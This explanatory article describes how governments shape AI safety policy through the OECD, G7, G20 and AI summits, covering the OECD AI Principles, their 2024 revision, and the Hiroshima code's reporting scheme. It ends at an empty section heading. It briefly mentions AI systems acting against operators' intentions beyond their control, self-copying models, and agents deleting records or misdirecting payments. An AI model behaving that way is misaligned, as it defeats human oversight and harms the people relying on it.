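# How national governments work with the OECD and other international bodies on AI safety

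## Who speaks for a government on AI safety, and what an international body can ask of it

National governments co-operate on AI safety by trying to agree how companies and public bodies should build and use artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. They do most of this work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and the United Nations, all of which they set up for other purposes. Since 2023 governments have also held summits on AI alone. These gatherings mostly produce agreed texts, and each government then decides whether to act on them at home.

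"AI safety" in official usage usually covers misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Misuse is a person using a model to help design a weapon or break into a network. A malfunction is a failure such as a wrong diagnosis. Loss of control means a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The safety principle in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is that AI systems should pose no unreasonable risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

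"Security" has an older technical meaning, protecting an AI system from theft and tampering, but some governments now use the word more broadly, for threats to the nation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and advises ministers on their risks, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US government also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Replacing "safety" with "security" narrows the subject. For example, a hiring program that rejects qualified women is a concern under the OECD's principles but largely outside the British institute's remit. The change probably also makes agreement easier with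 governments that associate "safety" with regulating speech or slowing industry. Loss of control over AI fits under either word, and the British institute has continued to study it.

### The forums and their rules

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares national policies and sets common standards for them. Each member sends an ambassador to its Council. The Secretary-General, who heads the staff, chairs the Council. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no participating government objects. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as "Key Partners", which join policy discussions without being members.

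The G7 is much looser. It brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. One country holds the presidency each year, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. That country hosts the meetings, supplies the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate for their leaders, prepare the final declaration. France's sherpa is traditionally the president's diplomatic adviser, who also handles wars, trade and debt, and may therefore give up a paragraph on AI in exchange for one on another subject.

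Sherpas also prepare the texts of the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. These texts reach governments that the G7's do not, including those of China, India and Russia. The host again has great influence. Bloomberg's *Poland to join US-hosted G20 Summit as South Africa is shunned* (2025) notes that the host largely sets the agenda. According to the G7 Research Group, hosts of both groups traditionally act as custodians and help the other members reach agreement.

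Each of the United Nations' 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote, but it can also pass one over a government's objection. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations, so a government that loses a vote has no legal duty to comply.

The AI summits have no fixed membership. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and later ones took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government chooses the guests, and its officials draft a statement and negotiate it with the other delegations. Each government then decides whether to sign, and a refusal does not block the statement.

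At the OECD, by contrast, one determined delegation can hold up a text, so drafters use wording that every government can accept. The OECD's safety principle has several examples. Ways to override a system should be in place "as appropriate", and measures to protect the integrity of information should be in place "where technically feasible". Such phrases let a country with strict AI laws and a country with none agree to the same sentence, but they also make it hard to show later that anyone has broken it.

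France found another way to manage disagreement at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), the presidency divided the outcome into nine declarations and let the invited partner countries choose which to endorse. All of the partners endorsed the one on a safe digital space for young people, while support for the rest varied. Dividing the text kept disagreement over some parts from blocking the popular ones, but it left each declaration with its own list of supporters.

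A host can also change which governments attend a meeting. The United States held the first sherpa meeting of its G20 presidency in December 2025. The State Department's list of participants, reproduced in Public TV English's *US holds first G20 Sherpa meeting without South Africa* (2025), includes Poland as a guest and omits South Africa. South Africa was still a G20 member and, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026), belonged to the organising committee as the previous host. A government that is absent from a meeting cannot object there, so a claim that "the G20 agreed" is worth checking against the list of participants.

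### How the OECD works on AI

Ambassadors on the OECD Council leave the drafting of AI policy to the Digital Policy Committee, one of the organisation's more than 300 committees and other groups, and, since 2022, to that committee's Working Party on AI Governance. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, member governments nominate the working party's delegates, who are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. Representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also take part.

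The expert groups sit below the working party. Under their terms of reference (OECD, 2024), they are advisory, are not official bodies and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name. A member country may nominate up to two experts to each group. The experts are unpaid and meet online for about ninety minutes every six to eight weeks. Their co-chairs aim for full consensus, in which nobody speaks against a paper, but may accept "rough consensus", in which a majority agrees and a minority does not. If the group reaches neither, the staff may still use the discussion in a report, provided they describe the disagreement neutrally.

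Those staff are the secretariat, which has more than 3,500 people across all subjects, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*. On AI, it coordinates the expert groups, proposes their co-chairs and carries out the programme of work that governments approve. Governments make the final decisions, but the secretariat is the one working full time on a document for most of its development.

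The AI Recommendation of 2019 went through these layers in a year. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft and approved it in March 2019, and ministers adopted it at the Council that May. Some members of the expert group were government officials. Its chair, according to the OECD's list of participants, was Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's science ministry who also chaired the parent committee. Australia sent officials from its industry department, while Canada's experts included a director from a research institute.

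The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) gives some countries outside the OECD a place in this work. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in 2020 to promote responsible AI. The OECD housed its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, and negotiations on a new one failed. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), members extended the arrangement by six months, considered finding a secretariat elsewhere, and chose instead to combine their work with the OECD's. The note went to ministers for approval by 28 June 2024, two days after their officials had cleared it, and the secretariat was to treat silence as consent. International bodies often use this "written procedure", in which a proposal is adopted by consensus unless a member objects in time.

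The enlarged partnership has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Ministers meet as its Council and give general direction. Officials meet twice a year as its Plenary, which approves reports and admits new members by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year.

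Eight of the 46 countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The concept note gives them "equal footing" in all of the partnership's discussions and decisions, and one member asked the drafters to clarify this. But only the OECD Council can amend the Recommendation on which the partnership rests. India, for example, can block a GPAI report but has no seat on the Council. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI.

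### The lead departments

In each government, one ministry, called the lead department, usually holds the AI brief and drafts the country's position for international talks. In the United Kingdom it is the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute would move there as the government broke up the science department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce. *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that his post also sits partly in the business department. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the taskforce a remit focused mainly on growth and better public services, and includes one sentence on the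 security institute.

The United States has no AI ministry. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads on policy, the Commerce Department houses the government's model-testing centre, and the State Department handles the diplomacy.

In Japan the Cabinet Office coordinates national AI strategy, while the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has long done much of the international work. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* lists among its speakers Yoichi Iida, a former official of that ministry who was chairing the OECD's Digital Policy Committee in 2025. India's speaker at the same session came from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI there. In Canada the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads on AI. Canada also has a senior AI post,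 and Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) presents Britain's appointment of a cabinet-level AI minister as following the example of Canada and France.

None of the five leads is a defence or interior ministry. Officials who negotiate on AI safety therefore tend to work for ministers who also want more AI in the economy.

### The path of a national position

A government's position can start with a practical problem in one ministry, as it did in Costa Rica. While officials at the country's science ministry were writing a national AI strategy, they found the OECD principles ethically sound but difficult to turn into policy. Marlon Avalos, a director at the ministry, told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 that if a stable and technically skilled country had this trouble, others surely would too (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd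 Toolkit*, 2025). The ministry proposed a toolkit that combines an online self-assessment for governments with a collection of policies that comparable countries have tried.

Other ministries normally have to clear a position before the government presents it abroad. The treasury looks at the cost, which is trivial for GPAI's annual fee but not for a promise to build a testing institute. The foreign ministry checks the draft against what the country has told its allies and the agreements it has signed, and the security ministries look for anything that might expose or restrict military and intelligence work. In Britain, a minister usually gets clearance through a "write-round", a letter asking cabinet colleagues to agree by a deadline. In France, a foreign ministry department that covers the G7, the G20 and the OECD prepares summits with the other ministries concerned. Each ministry can remove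 a sentence, so a national position has often lost its boldest parts before other governments see it.

Negotiation follows, much of it by e-mail. GPAI delegates are supposed to receive papers three weeks before a Plenary, so a lead department has about that long to consult everyone at home. Costa Rica needed allies for its toolkit, and Japan, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea supported it. The toolkit had become the membership's project rather than one ministry's by the time the secretariat took over the design and planned workshops with governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, beginning in Thailand.

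Officials then endorse the text if it is a technical paper, and ministers or leaders endorse it if it is a declaration. Endorsement changes nothing inside a country until the lead department turns the text into a law, a budget line or guidance for companies, and it may well need another ministry or parliament to do so.

Finally, the Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on the AI Recommendation within five years of its latest revision, so by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The officials who carry out the Recommendation at home sit on the committee that reports on how well countries have done so. Ministers also answer to their own parliaments, usually in less detail. For example, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a British minister mentioned having been at the OECD that week to support the spread of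 principles for AI policy-making.

### The forms an outcome can take

A government's obligations depend on the kind of text it has accepted. The table lists these kinds from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it contains | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Shared aims, in the name of ministers or leaders | Nobody in law | Usually nobody |
| Principles | General rules of conduct, such as those in an OECD Recommendation | Nobody in law, though adherents accept an expectation to do their best | A committee of the same governments |
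| Voluntary commitment | A specific public promise by a state or company | Whoever made it, with no court or regulator to enforce it | Journalists and researchers, sometimes through a questionnaire |
| Technical standard | Detailed requirements from a standards body | Firms that adopt it, or that must meet it under a law or contract | Auditors and certifiers |
| Treaty | Duties under international law | States that ratify it | A body that the treaty sets up, and sometimes national courts |

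The table's order is approximate. A technical standard has no legal force of its own, but once a law refers to it, a firm that falls short may lose access to a market, which can have more serious consequences than breaching a vaguely worded treaty. In the second row, an "adherent" is any country, inside or outside the OECD, that has formally accepted a Recommendation.

In 2019, OECD governments chose a Recommendation for AI. They could have gone further and chosen a Decision, a legal instrument that binds every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it.

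The first treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly notes that the convention opened for signature in September 2024. A government that signs such a treaty commits to little more than avoiding acts that would defeat its purpose. The full duties begin only once the government has ratified the treaty and enough other states have done the same for it to enter into force. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in parliament.

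## The OECD AI Principles: agreeing a shared standard and monitoring it

The OECD AI Principles are ten provisions in the Recommendation that the organisation's Council adopted on 22 May 2019. Five set out how AI systems should work and what the people responsible for them should do, and the other five are policies for governments to pursue. The Recommendation has no legal force, but its definition of an AI system is now part of European Union law.

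### How governments agreed the text

The OECD had worked on AI for two years before its Digital Policy Committee called in the expert group. The OECD's timeline begins with a forum on the technology's future in 2016 and a policy conference in 2017. This work led the organisation to conclude that governments needed a stable international policy environment so that people would trust and use AI. According to the OECD, the committee then asked the experts to scope principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The committee had therefore decided that wider use of AI was desirable before the experts first met.

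The experts came from ministries, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and the technical community. Their group was informal, so its final paper did not commit any government to its contents. National delegations took over when the committee turned the paper into a draft. They consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in March 2019. A lead department that disliked any of the wording had to object before that approval or raise the matter with ministers two months later.

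At the ministerial meeting in May, 42 governments adopted the OECD AI Principles. They were the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

A month later, at their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. This brought the OECD's wording to countries, such as China, that had not signed in May. It is less clear how much those governments accepted. The background note to the Recommendation describes the leaders as "welcoming" the G20 principles, while a progress report to the Council by the OECD (2024) describes them as "endorsing" the same document. In diplomatic usage, "welcoming" is weaker, since a government can welcome a text without promising to follow it. Supporting the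 G20 principles also did not make a country an adherent to the Recommendation.

According to the OECD's overview of the principles, they currently have 47 adherents, including all 38 OECD members. In December 2023 the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts ten non-members at that point, which would make the total 48. The difference may be due to the European Union, which the OECD's 2024 report lists separately from the adherents.

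### The ten principles

Governments adopted the Recommendation, but most of the duties in its first five principles fall on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. These include companies that train models and hospitals that use them, neither of which have signed up to the Recommendation. Adherents promise to promote and implement the principles and call on AI actors to do the same.

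The first principle is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone involved with AI should seek good outcomes "for people and the planet", such as less inequality. The second is respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, which include privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. Under the third, transparency and explainability, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result. The fourth is robustness, security and safety. Under the fifth, accountability, AI actors should be answerable for whether their systems work properly, keep records so that others can trace a decision, and manage risks at every stage.

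The OECD AI Principles make five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up the data and computing infrastructure AI needs, adopt policies that help trustworthy systems reach the market, prepare people for changes in work, and co-operate internationally. Most of this is about making AI easier to develop and use, although the recommendation on work also covers retraining and social protection for people who lose their jobs. Under the Principles, governments should review their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". None of the five recommendations requires a government to ban a use of AI, license developers or inspect models before release.

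In the preamble, governments justified combining safety with growth on the grounds that AI will spread only if people trust it, so a country that makes its systems trustworthy will also sell more of them. They hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This reasoning is sound where the customer bears the harm, since a bank will stop paying for a credit-scoring system that keeps making mistakes. It is much less convincing where the harm falls on someone else. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the harm falls on patients who never chose the product, and the developer may not lose any customers.

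### What changed in the safety principle

The Council revised the Recommendation in May 2024, and the principle on robustness, security and safety changed more than most. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2019 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | No unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions | The same, with security risks added |
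| Overriding, repairing or retiring a system | Absent | Mechanisms for systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour |
| Integrity of information | Absent | Mechanisms to strengthen it while respecting freedom of expression |
| Traceable records of data and decisions | Part of this principle | Part of the accountability principle |
| Risk management at each stage | Part of this principle | Part of the accountability principle, with labour and intellectual property rights added to the list of risks |

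The OECD's report to the Council proposing these changes gives a reason for each. The provision on overriding a system came from discussions about humans losing control of AI, a leading topic at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. The provision on information came from the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video realistic enough to mislead voters. The OECD moved traceability and risk management because they apply to every principle, not only to safety.

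Loss of control was a specialist concern when governments wrote the 2019 text. Five years later all 38 OECD members accepted a sentence that responds to it, including governments that disagree about how likely the danger is. They could agree partly because the sentence includes the words "as appropriate" and partly because it gives nobody a specific duty. Under the 2019 version, AI actors had to keep records and manage risks, but the new provision is only that mechanisms "should be in place". When a company builds a product on another company's model, each can reasonably expect the other to provide a way to shut the system down. "Undesired behaviour" is also undefined, and a developer, a customer and a regulator may each want the system to behave differently.

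The 2024 report cites mostly measures on other subjects as evidence that adherents were carrying out the safety principle. Canada requires federal bodies to publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system for administrative decisions. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom had passed or amended laws on self-driving cars. None of the examples concerns the general-purpose models that prompted the revision, though they are real safeguards and the traffic laws, unlike the principle, can be enforced. The committee's next report, due by 2029, will be the first to cover the revised wording.

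### The definition of an AI system

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

Inference separates AI from ordinary software here. A payroll program applies a tax rate someone typed in, whereas a spam filter works out from past messages which new ones to block.

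The Council adopted this wording on 8 November 2023, six months before it revised the principles. The word "content" was new and made clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators. The reference to implicit objectives was also new, and it suits language models because nobody writes out everything such a model is meant to achieve. The new text also allows for input from machines as well as people, and for systems that keep changing after release.

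The committee had approved the draft only three weeks earlier. The OECD attributes the timing to a "window of opportunity" in 2023 but does not say what the opportunity was. European Union legislators were then finalising the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the most likely explanation is a wish to have the same definition in both documents.

The EU's AI Act adopted the OECD's new definition of an AI system. Because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, the OECD's wording became law in 27 countries without a vote in national parliaments. The Council of Europe used the same definition and the OECD's proposed description of an AI system's lifecycle in its AI treaty, whose text negotiators finished in March 2024. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use both in their legislation, regulations or guidance.

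The definition helps to decide which products the AI Act covers. A hiring tool that infers its recommendations from data is an AI system, and the Act classes certain recruitment systems as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through an assessment before sale and monitor it afterwards. The EU set these duties, not the OECD. The United Kingdom based its cross-sector principles on the same Recommendation, but made them non-binding and left existing regulators to apply them. A company's product can therefore count as an AI system in both the UK and the EU but face quite different obligations in each.

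The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without the OECD, but the OECD made it more likely that other governments would regulate the same thing. This helps firms that sell in several countries, and officials who want to compare accident reports or test results across borders.

### How the OECD follows what adherents do

Monitoring relies mainly on what governments report about themselves. Since 2020 the OECD has kept a public database of national AI policies. Twice a year it invites a contact point in each of about 70 jurisdictions to enter new policies in a structured survey, with fields such as budget and target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, of which adherents and the European Union had reported 850. Forty-one of the 46 adherents at that time had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

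The secretariat draws on the database for its implementation reports. The Digital Policy Committee approved the first in 2021 and another in 2023. The 2023 report covers national strategies, the bodies that oversee them, and the different ways countries regulate AI. A fuller report went to the Council in 2024 and led to that year's revision of the Principles.

The 2024 report finds that evidence "indicates progress" on each of the ten principles, though it says governments should do more to monitor AI's effects on jobs. It names no country as having fallen short. Its evidence is mostly a list of things that governments had set up or proposed, some of which did not last. Canada's AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI the same month.

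To fill gaps in the database, the secretariat sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023, but few answered some parts of it. The report states that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but only seven answered that question, according to the note under the chart. Seventeen answered the matching question about opportunities, where productivity came first. The findings are better read as the opinions of those who replied than as the view of all 46 governments.

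Some adherents asked for stronger monitoring, with benchmarks for comparing themselves with others. The OECD had already begun work on an index, and one early aim was to inform the 2024 review, according to the OECD's page on the expert group. The OECD published the index in February 2026, nearly two years too late to inform the review.

The OECD.AI Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. The technical paper by the OECD (2026) describes how the staff combine 28 indicators into a score:

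1. They convert data from different sources into a comparable form and estimate the values that are missing.
2. They put every indicator on a common scale, so that they can add a sum of money to a count of policies.
3. They give each indicator a weight and combine the results.

The choice of weights can affect the results. A country with generous research funding and few training schemes, for example, will score higher if research counts for more. A country with many gaps in its data gets a less certain score, because the score is based partly on estimates. The OECD tested how sensitive the results were to such choices, according to a summary by the Ukrainian repository NRAT (2026). The summary also reports that scores for 2023 and 2024 differed widely between countries and between components.

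For now the Index covers only OECD members. Experts from governments, universities and other bodies met eight times over two years to develop it, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The staff presented the method and results to the working party five times. The OECD publishes a profile of each country but says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure implementation in absolute terms. It also advises caution when comparing one year with the next, since the indicators may change. A minister can still use the Index to see where the country trails its neighbours, for example on skills, and then look into the reasons.

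The AI Policy Toolkit that Costa Rica proposed is meant to help governments rather than monitor them, and they do not have to use it or adopt its suggestions. The OECD launched the first version in June 2026. It searches by meaning as well as exact words, so an official who types "farmers without internet access" could find a relevant programme with a different title. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the interviews and workshops behind the toolkit showed how much AI policy depends on a country's institutions and level of digital development. The OECD plans to add more guidance on particular sectors, infrastructure and regulation.

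### Are the principles too general to change conduct?

In the 2024 questionnaire, some governments that adhere to the principles reported that the main obstacle to carrying them out was their "high-level and wide-ranging nature", which made it hard to derive practical measures from them. Several wanted the OECD to help turn the principles into technical standards and certification. One questioned how well the principles deal with frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, and wanted more work to find out. Others thought governments would also need regulation.

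The usual reply is that governments need common definitions and reporting first, because they cannot compare or enforce rules until they agree on what the rules apply to. The history of the definition supports this, since the 2023 wording went from an OECD committee into a binding law with penalties in less than a year. The principles have also shaped policy more loosely. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had used them in their national AI strategies, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector.

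Reporting is a weaker answer to the criticism that the principles are too general. Governments have reported to the OECD for six years, but they still mainly report that policies exist. When a government publishes a strategy based on the principles, companies gain no new duties. Where conduct has had to change, as with automated decisions in Canada's federal bodies, a specific national rule required it, and it is hard to tell whether the country would have written that rule anyway. The criticism therefore seems right about the principles on their own, but it is wrong about the Recommendation as a whole, because legislators were able to use one precise part of it.

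The OECD has tried to close the gap with more detailed documents. In February 2026 it published due diligence guidance for responsible AI, which it says helps businesses manage AI risks. It also runs a reporting scheme for companies that develop advanced AI, and both the guidance and the scheme are voluntary.

The Index measures the five recommendations to governments but not the five principles for AI systems, which include robustness, security and safety, so its scores don't show how safe a country's AI systems are. A country that buys computing capacity for its universities and opens a hundred training centres will probably raise its score, whether or not any developer there can shut down a system that misbehaves. Similarly, a low score may reflect a small research budget in a country where AI has caused little harm.

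An index of policies can show whether a government has set up the institutions that safety work needs, such as a body with the staff to apply a rule, but it cannot show that those institutions work. It can also show that a government has done nothing, which is useful to a parliament or a journalist. National scores are especially limited for advanced AI, because a handful of companies in a few countries develop the leading models and people use them almost everywhere. The safety of a chatbot in Lisbon depends largely on decisions its developer made in California, and Portugal's score contains little information about those decisions.

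Records of actual harm would be more direct evidence. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from the international press. The OECD started with press reports because many incidents never become public. Since the monitor relies on press coverage, a rise in its count may reflect more accidents or just more journalists looking for them.

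## The Hiroshima process: G7 governments ask companies to report through the OECD

Governments wrote the OECD principles before chatbots and image generators came into wide use. By spring 2023 companies were releasing such systems quickly, and most countries had no rules for them. Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, used the leaders' summit in Hiroshima in May to start talks on what the companies should do. These talks, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), produced a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. The OECD now runs a public questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they follow the code.

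### Why the G7 chose a code

The leaders gave the work to their ministers, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group. The ministers responsible for digital affairs and technology ran the talks. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took a leading part and still maintains the official documents. The leaders issued the code on 30 October. Habuka and Socol de la Osa record in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the digital and technology ministers endorsed a wider package on 1 December. The package also contains guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

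The European Union was negotiating its binding AI Act, while fellow G7 members Japan and the United States had no comparable law. A voluntary code let the G7 agree in about five months despite these differences, because no parliament had to approve it and each government could carry it out in its own way. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* presents itself as a stopgap that organisations should follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

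### The eleven actions

The code is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including universities and public bodies as well as companies. They should:

1. identify, test for and reduce risks before and after release, with outside testers as well as their own
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use, and deal with them
3. publish what each system can do, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests
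4. share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers
5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk
6. protect their systems against theft, including theft by their own staff
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where technically feasible
8. give priority to research on safety and on reducing harm to society
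9. give priority to AI that addresses major problems such as climate change, disease and poor education
10. help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action, which is the most detailed, names the risks that developers should test for. These include help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, and models copying themselves or training other models. The G7 therefore addressed a form of loss of control about six months before the OECD added its provision on overriding AI systems.

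The code sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial". The ninth action has little to do with safety, and a company could carry it out by funding a health project while neglecting the first action.

### How the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire

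The G7 governments promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. Italy made this a priority when it took over the presidency in 2024. After ministers met in Trento that March, officials in the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism. The OECD already had staff and a network of AI experts who could do the work.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with businesses, academics and civil-society groups and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September. It still had to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, so that companies would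 not have to repeat themselves, and to design an online form and a brand for participants.

The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each covering one or more of the code's actions. Almost all the questions are open-ended. Organisations can take part only if they are based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in another country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation, so Chinese developers cannot take part.

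The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, looked at the first 24. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. None was based in France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three governments had helped to write the code.

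Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency. Its main purpose is to bring in smaller firms. The form is simpler and distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications on them, or only use them. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running code with little human involvement. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it.

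By the end of November the OECD had published 35 reports on version 2.0. Ten came from France, which had supplied none in the first round, so the presidency probably helped to recruit participants. The French participants include specialist firms such as the legal research company Jus Mundi. There was still no report from an organisation based in Italy or the United Kingdom. Fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged were on the list, and those missing included Amazon and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. It has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

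### A thin answer and a full one

The first question in version 1 is how an organisation defines and classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". The OECD's safety principle does not define "unreasonable", so a developer's own definition is useful.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a single sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. The answer itself gives little detail, but on the Hub Anthropic describes a policy of adding safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability, and lists it under both the G7 code and the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. Readers who want to compare Anthropic with other developers have to find this themselves. The company can also revise the linked page later, which makes it hard to establish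 what the answer was in April 2025. Most of the report's answers refer readers elsewhere in this way. The report is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that a fuller answer on risk would name the harms the organisation considers and explain how it decides which matter most. It would also say who has the authority to act on a serious risk, and at what stage of development they review it. For example, a developer might write that it will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and name the committee that decides whether a model does so.

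Some published answers come closer to this standard. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a firm with fewer than ten employees that checks which other tools each AI tool can reach and what it could do without human action. Anthropic's 2025 report gives a fuller answer to a question about staff training. It says all employees take security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about the company's policy on dangerous capabilities during their induction. An auditor could check that claim against training records, but could do little with a link to a policy.

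### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covers the 20 reports available at the time. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced testing methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies with consumer products often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which outsiders usually can't read.

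Most organisations told people when they were dealing with AI, but few had technical tools for marking its output. Some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar methods. The summary gives almost no numbers beyond the 20 reports, instead using words such as "many", "most" and "a small number". Open-ended answers are difficult to count, especially when some organisations describe a single model and others a whole company.

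Version 2.0 combines tick-boxes with written explanations, so OECD staff can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each one means by it. The OECD published its first post on the results, *Inside AI risk management*, on 23 November 2026. The post is the first in a series and draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September.

The second post, published on 1 December, is about AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or use. The table shows what those 26 reported.

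| What the organisation reported | Number of the 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| How it deals with agents in managing risk throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments that cover the agent's tools, data and surroundings as well as the model | 8 |

The last row matters because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on which systems it can access. A model that gives a wrong answer in a chat window may do little harm, but the same model can delete records or pay the wrong supplier if a company connects it to its databases and bank account. Only 31% of the organisations with agents described an assessment that considers this access, though others may carry one out without having mentioned it.

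The figures do not show how common these practices are among companies in general, because the organisations volunteered to report publicly on how they manage risk and probably take more care over it than most.

### What the scheme does not do

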